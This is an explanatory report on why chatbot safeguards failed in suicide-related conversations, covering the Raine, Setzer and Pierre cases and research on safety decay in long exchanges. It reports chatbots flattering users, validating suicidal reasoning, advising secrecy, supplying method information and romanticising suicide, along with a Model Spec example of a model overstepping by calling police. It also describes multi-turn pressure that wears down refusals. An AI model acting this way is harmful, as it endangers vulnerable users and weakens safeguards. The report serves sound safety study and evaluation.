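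The risk also accumulates with each message. Suppose a chatbot answers 99 percent of messages from suicidal users safely. A user who sends 200 such messages would still receive about two harmful replies, even if the safeguards never weakened. Ending the conversation early would prevent those replies, but it would also prevent any later referral that the person might have accepted. A rule that requires the chatbot to stop is also easier to test, because a tester can see at once whether it did.

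A combined rule seems better than either extreme. The chatbot would always refuse to give information about methods, refer the person to help in its first reply, and then keep talking mainly to help them reach someone. OpenAI's sample answer comes close to this but does not cover what to do when the user ignores the referral. In March, ChatGPT suggested that Adam reach out for help and then carried on, and the rules did not specify how long it should persist.

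The choice between refusing and continuing to talk probably mattered most for the replies involving validation and secrecy. Those replies developed in conversations that a strict refusal rule would have cut short if ChatGPT had followed it. All three versions of the rules already prohibited giving information about methods, so no rule change was needed there.

### Why flags led to no intervention

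The rules governed what ChatGPT wrote, while a moderation classifier helped detect when a user was in danger. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* describes the classifier as typically invisible to the user. Raine and Raine allege that it examined every message and image Adam sent and gave each a probability in categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content.

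Just over half of the messages that the family's lawyers count as flagged scored 50 percent or lower, and the lawyers do not say what score triggers a flag. They say OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations.

OpenAI had some reason not to act on every flag. The lawyers quote a claim from its documentation that the classifier detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. If the remaining 0.2 percent were all false alarms, 100 million harmless messages would produce 200,000 of them. No team could read that many conversations, and responding intrusively to each would disturb many people who were in no danger.

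This does not excuse inaction when one account is flagged repeatedly for months, because a long series of flags is much stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose ten messages each have a 30 percent chance of being a real sign of suicidal intent. No single message would cross a 50 percent threshold, but if the chances were independent, the probability that at least one was real would be about 97 percent. Messages from one person are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. But a system that discards each score before processing the next message cannot detect the accumulation.

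The action a score triggers matters as much as the threshold, because software can flag a disclosure correctly and still do nothing about it. The automatic blocking that OpenAI described in August 2025 covered only ChatGPT's replies and the images it generated, so it did not apply to Adam's disclosures, which were in his own messages. Blocking those messages would have been the wrong response anyway. He needed a crisis notice, a more cautious model or an alert to a person who could help. OpenAI announced more measures of this kind after his parents sued.

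ChatGPT's harmful replies are harder to explain, since the automatic block was meant to stop such text. OpenAI has admitted in general terms that the classifiers made mistakes, but it has not publicly explained why any particular reply to Adam got through.

It is also unclear whether any system flagged Adam's messages while he was alive. The lawyers write that OpenAI tracked his crisis in real time, but they do not explain how they obtained the scores. They attribute one score to the Moderation API, a version of the classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers. The lawyers could have run his chat logs through that tool after his death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what OpenAI recorded at the time. Internal records could settle the question, which matters a great deal to a claim of intentional misconduct.

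### What was possible and what was in use

The lawyers argue that OpenAI had the means to stop dangerous conversations but chose not to use them for suicide. Part of their evidence is that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and once refused Adam an image of a public figure because the request broke its content policy.

The comparison proves less than they suggest, because refusing one request is different from ending a conversation or alerting someone. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but on 21 March it did not keep refusing.

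The Raine family's lawyers also claim that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for signs of rising risk. Adam's account contained data for such an analysis. According to the complaint, 67 percent of his conversations included mental health themes, his sessions often ran past two in the morning, and ChatGPT's memory included his age. Combining these facts with a count of flags would not have required a major technical advance. But the lawyers cite no document showing that OpenAI had a working system of this kind for suicide risk, so the capability remains an allegation.

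In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was training ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress when judging a request, which suggests that ChatGPT had needed to get better at connecting messages.

The lawyers say that Adam's last photograph scored 0 percent for self-harm risk. His earlier photographs showed injuries, whereas the last one showed preparations. A classifier that receives only the picture has no access to the four attempts or the months of messages before it. But many people would have found the photograph alarming without that history, so the score suggests that the classifier was also poor at recognising this kind of image.

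The model writing ChatGPT's replies had access to at least one earlier disclosure that night, but nothing in the published record indicates that it could alert anyone.

### Human review and privacy

The Model Spec did not call for ChatGPT to contact anyone itself. In one example from February 2025, a user is frightened by a stranger outside their home, and a reply in which the model says it is calling the police is marked as overstepping. The model was supposed to advise the user to call emergency services instead. Any outside intervention for Adam therefore had to come from OpenAI's staff or another part of the product.

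In August 2025, OpenAI was limiting human review to users who planned to harm others. If the same limit applied in spring 2025, Adam's conversations would not have reached a reviewer who could act, even with a perfect classifier.

OpenAI's privacy argument against referring self-harm cases to the police has some force. People may disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot because they expect nobody else to find out, and the prospect of a police visit could stop them. A mistaken visit could also frighten or endanger someone. But OpenAI had options short of calling the police. It could have shown Adam a persistent crisis notice without anyone reading his messages, or asked him to choose a relative it could contact.

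Privacy is a weaker reason not to act when the user is 16. Parents are responsible for their child's safety in a way that strangers and police officers are not, and Adam had written that he wanted somebody to find out and stop him. Alerting parents might still be risky for other teenagers, such as those whose distress comes from abuse at home, so OpenAI would have needed to choose the contact carefully.

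## Why safeguards weaken in long exchanges: OpenAI's admission of August 2025 and the possible causes

In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

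In the post, OpenAI mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who used ChatGPT during acute crises, but it doesn't name Adam Raine or admit that this breakdown happened in anyone's conversations. It also doesn't explain how many messages make an exchange long, how often the safeguards fail or what causes the decline. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", so it knew before August, but the post doesn't show whether it knew by April, when Adam died.

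OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards within long conversations, but was still researching how to make them work when someone discloses suicidal thoughts in one chat and then starts another. This problem is separate from degraded training, because the model in the second chat may never have received the disclosure.

Adam's published conversations only partly match OpenAI's example, because ChatGPT alternated between referrals and harmful replies through March. The contrast between its replies of 10 March and 7 April fits the example better.

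### A late failure without any decline

A chatbot can also fail late in a relationship without getting any worse, because the user has received so many replies. Suppose each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe. The probability of at least one unsafe reply is then less than 10 percent over 100 replies, but about 63 percent over 1,000.

At this rate, half of all users would still have had no unsafe reply after about 690 replies. Anyone reading one of their chat logs might see hundreds of safe replies followed by a dangerous one and conclude that the safeguard had weakened. OpenAI's example of a hotline number followed much later by an unsafe answer could arise in the same way.

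The lawyers' figures for Adam imply about 1,240 chats with self-harm language in March and April 2025. By a rough calculation, a constant failure rate of 0.1 percent would produce one or two unsafe replies among them. The complaint describes harmful replies on at least seven occasions in those weeks, and the chance of seven or more failures at that rate is about 1 in 3,000. If the lawyers' figures are right, the failure rate was well above 0.1 percent, but it may not have risen over time, since a constant rate of about 0.6 percent would produce seven failures on average.

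The calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. That is doubtful, because an unsafe reply stays in the context window and can influence later ones.

### Comparing short and long tests

Developers often test a model both on single messages and in conversations of several turns, and the multi-turn score is usually lower. Length may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published results for suicide and self-harm that show why. The table gives the share of cases in which each model responded appropriately.

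| Model | Single message with clear risk | Conversation of several turns | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 scored 41 points lower in conversations of several turns than on single messages, but the longer test was also harder to pass. The single-message scores cover clearly dangerous requests, while the conversations varied in severity. In the conversations, Anthropic also checked whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so a model could lose marks for excessive caution as well as for a dangerous reply.

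The comparison between models is more informative because both were given the same tests. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the single-message score rose by about one point, while the score over several turns rose by 30. A developer who tested only single messages would have missed almost all of this improvement, and would not have known how much room Opus 4.1 had for improvement over several turns.

Scores can also shift because the test changes. OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card with each major model. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI scored the August version of the model at 0.805 for refusing self-harm instructions and the October version at 0.890. The GPT-5.1 card lists 0.858 and 0.943 for what appear to be the same two versions. OpenAI had warned in the addendum that the evaluations were new and might change, and that their error rates did not represent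 average traffic. A fair comparison of short and long conversations would have to use the same requests and scoring and vary only the length.

### Safety training on short conversations

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) states that most safety training uses examples with a single harmful request. Such training makes a safe reply likely in conversations that resemble the examples. After several hundred messages, the context window contains much text unlike anything in that training, so a safe reply may become less likely.

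Salmani and Lewis tested three downloadable models made by OpenAI, Meta and Google. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, while a separate classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Between 85 and 100 percent of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38 to 61 percent by the sixth reply and 15 to 44 percent by the 51st.

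Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, the share of safe replies from OpenAI's model fell from 90 to 46 percent over the first six replies, then to 28 percent over the next 45. If crisis responses followed the same pattern, a safeguard could fail in a single evening, and months of use would matter less than they seem to in the three cases.

That condition is very uncertain, because the experiment didn't cover suicide and its simulated user never gave up trying to defeat the safeguards, which most people in crisis are not trying to do. Salmani and Lewis also relied on one automated grader, and they say the increasingly hostile conversation may have influenced it.

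Their results show a decline, but they don't establish that short training examples caused it. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, adding long conversations to the safety examples of only one, and comparing their replies late in long conversations. No such experiment appears to have been published, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### The model's own earlier replies

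A model tends to continue the pattern of its own earlier replies. If it has written fifty intimate messages, it is more likely to write another than to give a crisis number. Once it has affirmed part of a user's suicidal reasoning, it may also be more likely to do so again.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) isolated the effect of a model's earlier replies by neutralising them while restoring the apparent length of the history. The model's later behaviour changed, so the content of those replies mattered, not only the length of the conversation. The effect varied between models and tasks, and earlier replies sometimes helped.

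A related experiment suggests that shortening the conversation history might help. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested this on four models, using real conversations. Replacing all the model's past replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved the quality of the answers. With the full history, reasoning errors, invented facts and habits of style could spread from one reply to the next.

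Removing only the model's own replies would keep a user's disclosure of suicidal thoughts, while keeping only the latest exchange could delete it. But both studies measured general performance, not crisis responses, so a remedy that works for ordinary questions might fail in a crisis.

The last column of Anthropic's results covers real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, which users had shared as feedback. Anthropic asked newer models to continue these conversations, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. A model given such a history treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.5.

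A developer can therefore train a model to recover from poor earlier replies. But Anthropic did not report how the models handled the same conversations with those replies removed, so part of Opus 4.1's low score may reflect how difficult the users' messages were.

### Memory and personalisation

Memory can carry a pattern from one conversation to the next. For example, an app might store a note that a teenager considers the chatbot his only friend. In later chats, including ones that begin with homework, the note could make the model more likely to take his loneliness into account, but also more likely to agree that nobody else understands him.

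Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether such personal information makes models more agreeable. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the agreement or flattery they seem to want. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending 90 on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas and measured how readily each sided with the person asking. They compared answers given with no history, an artificial conversation, the student's real conversations, or a memory profile summarizing what those conversations revealed about the student.

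Memory profiles increased sycophancy by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the real conversations increased it by 25 percent, but the profiles had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

The artificial conversations contained nothing about the student, so they show the effect of a history without personal information. They raised sycophancy by 15 percent in Llama and 9 percent in Gemini. In Gemini, a memory profile had a much larger effect than this.

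None of the five models was GPT-4o, and the dilemmas were not about suicide. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

### Training on users' approval

The same post explains how training can produce sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score a model's replies for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. If users like replies that agree with them and their approval is weighted too heavily, the model learns to agree.

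OpenAI said this happened with a GPT-4o update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

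The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, not on people in despair, who may give a thumbs-up to a reply that puts them in more danger.

OpenAI's first statement, on 29 April, connected the problem to long exchanges. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces part of the statement, in which the company admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions evolve. A user may give a comforting reply a thumbs-up, but that rating cannot measure whether the reply strengthens a harmful belief over the following weeks.

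The withdrawn update cannot explain Adam's conversations, because he died two weeks before its release. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may have been sycophantic to a lesser degree. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while" before the update. It separately acknowledged rare instances in which the model had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Neither statement establishes how sycophantic Adam's version was.

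The April episode also doesn't isolate approval as the cause, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it thought the combination might have been responsible. A cleaner experiment would be to train two versions that differed only in the thumbs-up reward and compare them over long conversations about suicide.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, measured agreement over several turns but did not trace it to a particular kind of training. They gave models possible answers to medical questions one at a time. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer switched to incorrect suggestions almost as often as to correct ones, at rates of up to 50 percent. A model that accepts suggestions so indiscriminately might also accept a suicidal user's claim that his family would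 be better off without him.

Training a model to be less agreeable can make it push back too much. Anthropic also asked its models to continue a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10 percent of them, compared with 37 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to having made Opus push back less, because testers sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive. The 10 percent is hard to interpret because Anthropic had not selected conversations that clearly needed correction. The result does show that a model can recover well from a badly handled conversation about suicide and still rarely challenge users on other subjects.

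### Requests that grow more specific

The user's messages also change over a long exchange. Someone may begin with a general question and ask for a little more detail each time, so that each request seems a small step from the last answer. A person's crisis may also deepen, making each disclosure harder to answer safely. Both can happen without the user trying to get around a safeguard. Because the later messages are harder to handle, a model would fail more often late in such a conversation even if the length itself did not make it less reliable.

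*TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves for a medical problem. The first reply was fully safe in 2,915 conversations, but 1,789 of those (61.4 percent) later became unsafe. Most of them, 1,565, did so at the second reply, after one follow-up question.

About 27 percent of first replies were less than fully safe, whereas 63 percent of second replies were unsafe, so a constant risk of failure per reply does not explain this result. Length is also a poor explanation, because a conversation with two replies is hardly long. Among conversations that had begun safely, the unsafe share at the second reply ranged from 21.5 to 79.9 percent depending on the type of follow-up question. About a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second reply returned to a safe answer at the third.

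*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect inside three models. The researchers recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes, while the models behaved as ordinary assistants and while they played other characters. They used the difference to build a scale of how close any reply was to the assistant role. They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns.

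Coding and writing conversations kept the models near the assistant end of the scale, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. In one example, a model talking to a simulated user in distress drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the model's activations could move from the assistant end reduced the harmful behaviour.

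The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written, not on its previous position. A vulnerable disclosure could therefore move a model away from its usual role even early in a conversation.

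In Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, by contrast, the simulated user's messages became milder while the model's replies continued to get worse, which suggests that the accumulated history mattered. The two results may be compatible, because Lu and colleagues measured a model's role over 15 turns with users who weren't trying to extract anything, while Salmani and Lewis measured harmful content over many more turns with a user who was. Also, a message that a classifier rates as mild can refer back to an earlier harmful request.

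In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three models in long mental health dialogues, using both a fixed sequence of messages and an adaptive one. They argue that filters now easily catch obviously dangerous words, and that the greater danger is a model gradually crossing boundaries as it tries to comfort the user. This is closer to the harmful validation in Adam's case than to the information about methods.

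### How to separate the explanations

Comparing failure rates early and late in a conversation can show whether a safeguard weakens or just has more chances to fail, but only if the user's disclosures are similar at both stages. Otherwise, researchers could mistake harder messages for a weaker safeguard.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) comes close to this design. It estimated how often an open model, OLMo-2-32b, invited users who showed signs of suicide risk to continue the conversation. With the type of risk held constant, the model was 16 percent as likely to do so after seven turns as on the first. However, such invitations were already rare, and they differ from referrals. The same approach could track referrals, validation and information about suicide methods.

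Researchers could replay the message that drew a harmful reply in an actual case. They would need the full log, the stored memories, the app's instructions and the exact version of the model. Because a model's replies vary, they would have to generate many replies for each condition.

| What the model receives before the final message | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How dangerous the message is without any history |
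| An equally long but harmless conversation | Length alone |
| The real conversation, with the chatbot's replies replaced by safe ones | The influence of its own earlier replies |
| The real conversation, with and without stored memories | Memory and personalisation |
| The real conversation, but followed by the user's first disclosure instead of the final message | Whether later messages were harder to answer |

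These tests could not isolate the effects of short training examples or rewards for approval. Only a developer able to retrain the model could do that. OpenAI has since added simulated conversations about self-harm to its tests, beginning with GPT-5.3 Instant, but simulations cannot show what happened to a particular person.

### Which causes fit the three cases

Degraded safety training is an unlikely explanation in Pierre's case, because nothing indicates that Eliza had much safety training to begin with. Chai's reward model is a better explanation, because it aimed to keep people typing, which is close to seeking their approval. Eliza's earlier replies may also have reinforced the intimate tone, and Pierre's own messages became more dangerous. Nobody can say which of these factors mattered most without the full log.

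Setzer's case shows no clear decline in safeguards. Role-play probably mattered from the start, because the app set the model up to play a character rather than an assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models playing a role far from the assistant were more likely to answer harmful questions, though this also depended on the role. The character's earlier romantic replies could have made similar ones more likely. Increasingly specific requests don't explain the last published exchange well, because his message was less explicit than his earlier disclosures. Exposure to an unreliable chatbot could by itself explain much of what has been made public.

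Adam's case could involve all five causes. His questions about methods reportedly became more detailed after each answer, which fits gradual escalation. The validation and the advice to keep secrets fit a model that continued its earlier tone and agreed too readily. Memory could have carried that pattern between chats, and OpenAI's rule changes in 2024 and 2025 may also have contributed. But the model allegedly gave him information about methods in January, too early for months of accumulated conversation to explain it, and he had so many chats in March and April that even a fairly reliable model would have had many opportunities to fail.

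## September 2025 to October 2026: new safeguards and tests of them

A week after admitting that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long exchanges, OpenAI announced a 120-day programme of changes. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised to send some sensitive conversations to a different model and to give parents some control over their children's accounts. In 2026 OpenAI added age prediction and a way to alert an adult user's friend or relative. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors.

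### A different model for sensitive messages

ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses which of OpenAI's models answers a message. Under the September 2025 plan, the router would choose a reasoning model when a conversation showed signs of acute distress, even if the user had picked another model. Reasoning models work through a problem before writing an answer. OpenAI chose them because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

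OpenAI was testing the system by the end of that month. Willison (2025), a blog on software and AI, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system routes each message separately and that the switch between models is temporary. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

In a long exchange, a second model might break a harmful pattern because it did not write the earlier replies, but it still receives them in its context window and may continue in the same tone. The switch also happens only if the router detects a message that calls for it. Setzer's last published message, for example, did not mention death. OpenAI says the router uses the conversation's context, which might make the meaning of such a message clear, but neither announcement gives a figure for how often the router misses these messages.

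OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case. It first removed the model in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers who objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some of them had become attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for trying to please. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February.

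By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, so its removal from ChatGPT changed little for most people. Those who still chose it may have included the most attached users, for whom the change mattered more. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers can still use the model through the company's API, which lets other apps run OpenAI's models. A companion app could therefore still offer it.

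In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety notes that let ChatGPT take a user's earlier disclosure into account in a later chat. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes when a user's messages raise a serious concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI scored them at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note could distort ChatGPT's responses in every later chat that uses it.

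### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

In September 2025 OpenAI extended human review to some teenagers at risk of self-harm. It had previously limited this review to threats against others. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, automated systems look for signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm. A small team reviews these signs. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

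OpenAI accepted that this would cause some false alarms but argued that alerting a parent unnecessarily was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent answered.

Parents can also set quiet hours, during which ChatGPT does not work, and turn off its memory. Quiet hours could have kept Adam Raine off ChatGPT between one and five in the morning, when he had several of his most dangerous conversations. But his parents would have had to link the accounts and choose those hours without knowing that he was suicidal. Turning off memory might stop an unhealthy attachment from carrying over into new chats, although it could also remove details that would help ChatGPT detect danger.

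All of this depends on the teenager accepting the link, which they can later remove, although ChatGPT then notifies the parent. OpenAI warned that its guardrails were "not foolproof".

Age prediction is meant to reach teenagers whose parents have not linked an account and who haven't given their real age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the feature for consumer accounts in January. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day they are active and how they use ChatGPT over time, according to The Tech Outlook's *ChatGPT Update Brings Age Detection Feature; EU Rollout Coming Soon*. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie. The European Union was to get the feature some weeks after other regions.

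A long relationship with the chatbot should make a user's age easier to estimate, because it supplies more evidence. But the estimate mainly switches on stricter content settings, and OpenAI still cannot alert a parent it has no way to contact.

In May 2026, OpenAI began introducing Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature for adults. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send an alert, a step OpenAI aims to complete within an hour. The alert gives only the general reason for concern and includes no part of the chat.

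The feature brings in someone who can visit or stay with the user, and it protects privacy better than an automatic call to the police would. But an hour may be too long in an emergency. A person who has come to trust only the chatbot may never name a contact, and users can remove theirs at any time. OpenAI's announcements of the two kinds of alert include no figures for how many dangerous conversations its systems miss, so it's unclear how much protection the alerts add even for people who sign up.

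### Character.AI's restriction on minors

In late October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. They could still use characters in more restricted ways, such as making videos and stories. The company also announced new age checks.

This approach avoids the problem of keeping a character safe over thousands of replies by preventing minors from having such long exchanges. It would have ended Setzer's conversations with Dany if the app had correctly identified his age. The gradual reduction was a sensible precaution for users as attached as Setzer, who had tried to reach the app on other devices after his parents took his phone.

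The restriction does not apply to adults like Pierre, who was in his thirties. It also gives teenagers a reason to claim to be older. If a teenager passes as an adult, the safety of the conversation again depends on the characters' replies and the crisis pop-up.

### OpenAI's measurements of its own changes

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how often users talk to ChatGPT about suicide. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users, or 150,000 of every 100 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05 percent of all messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change significantly because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

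The company also compared an update to GPT-5, released on 3 October 2025, with earlier models. These results are self-reported, though clinicians helped to produce some of them:

- In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the August version.
- Clinicians who rated 630 answers found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.
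- In real use, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65 percent less common as it introduced the model and other safeguards.

The first and third results are consistent, because a rise from 77 to 91 percent means that failures fell from 23 to 9 in every hundred, a reduction of about 61 percent. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 9 percent is not the failure rate an ordinary user would see. The clinicians who rated these answers, along with answers on other mental health subjects, agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

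OpenAI said its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations. It based these on real situations and again selected cases that were likely to fail. It also published a chart in which the October model was safer than the August one when users asked for method information, and stayed safer as the conversation grew. This suggests progress on the problem OpenAI had admitted two months earlier.

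But OpenAI's post doesn't define a long conversation or explain whether the 95 percent refers to single replies or whole conversations. If 5 percent of replies fail independently, a user who receives 20 replies in a conversation has about a 64 percent chance of at least one failure, compared with 5 percent if the figure refers to whole conversations.

OpenAI reported further gains in May 2026, when it introduced the safety notes. It said safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent in long single conversations. In tests across several conversations, they improved by 39 percent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The company did not publish the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent, or from 20 to 30 percent, which would still leave most replies unsafe.

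OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reported that the share of replies that avoided encouraging an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. This is directly relevant to Adam's case, because ChatGPT came to replace other people in his conversations. However, OpenAI had built the test around replies that its existing models were getting wrong, so the earlier score probably understates how well the older model did in general.

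### Tests on companion apps

Outside researchers can test finished products as well as the models behind them. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. Most of the researchers work for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, and one works for the safety research group FAR.AI.

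They tested Replika, a companion app, and three kinds of character on Character.AI: a best friend, a therapist and a bullying "cheerleader". They also tested the general-purpose chatbots Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A language model simulated six users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each with a detailed history based partly on Singaporean research into suicide.

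Every user appeared in two versions, one with passive thoughts of suicide and one with an explicit plan. The researchers kept ten conversations of 20 turns for each combination of user, version and chatbot, making 960 in all. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. The harmful behaviours include giving information about methods, supporting a plan, romanticising suicide, shaming the user and presenting the chatbot as better than human relationships. One reply can be flagged for several behaviours.

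| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful flags | Average harmful flags per conversation, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

The therapist character did no better than the bully, so a reassuring description did not mean a character was safer. But three characters cannot represent the millions on Character.AI. Grok's result shows that a general-purpose chatbot can be as harmful as a companion app on this measure. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were flagged for harm at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

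The two kinds of product differed more clearly in how often they referred users to crisis help. When users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps did so in 5.4 percent of conversations and the general-purpose chatbots in 82.9 percent. When users had a plan, the rates rose to 17.9 and 96.7 percent. Liao and colleagues scored the chatbots' replies and did not report pop-ups separately, so an app may have displayed a crisis line in some conversations where the character never mentioned one.

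The companion apps also became more harmful when the danger was more explicit. Replika's average rose from 6 flags per conversation to 18, and the best friend's rose from about 11 to 21. In 70.8 percent of companion conversations with a user who had a plan, the chatbot romanticised suicide, supported the plan or gave method information. GPT-5.5 became less harmful, and its share of conversations with at least five flags fell from 23.3 to 10 percent.

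A chatbot could recognise the danger and still respond harmfully. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85 percent of its conversations, yet almost as many contained at least five harmful flags. The Character.AI configurations fully recognised the risk in 61.7 to 88.3 percent of conversations without a plan, but in only 16.7 to 28.3 percent of those with one. The scoring may explain part of this drop, because a reply counted as full recognition only if it matched the seriousness of the risk. The same mild expression of concern could therefore pass when there was no plan and fail when there was one.

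The scoring has other weaknesses. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but Liao and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-5.4's judgements with a human's on the conversations themselves. GPT-5.4 also scored GPT-5.5, which is made by the same company. Shaming a user counts the same as supplying method information, although the second may be far more dangerous. The detailed counts for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 add up to slightly more than the averages in the main text, but the difference is too small to change the chatbots' ranking.

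The simulated users wrote in styles suited to Singapore, sometimes mixing languages, and chatbots might respond differently to users elsewhere. Two of the simulated users were minors, aged 13 and 17, whom Character.AI's new restriction should have excluded from these chats. Liao and colleagues do not report the ages given at registration, so the results don't show that the age checks failed.

These results are the best evidence that harmful crisis responses remained common on companion apps long after Pierre and Setzer died. They do not show that the apps become worse over time, because the researchers published totals for each conversation rather than the rate of harmful replies at each turn, and 20 turns are few compared with Setzer's ten months on Character.AI.

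### What happens after a user refuses help

A different experiment measured persistence, meaning how many times a chatbot recommends outside help again after a user declines it. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for their preprint *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026).

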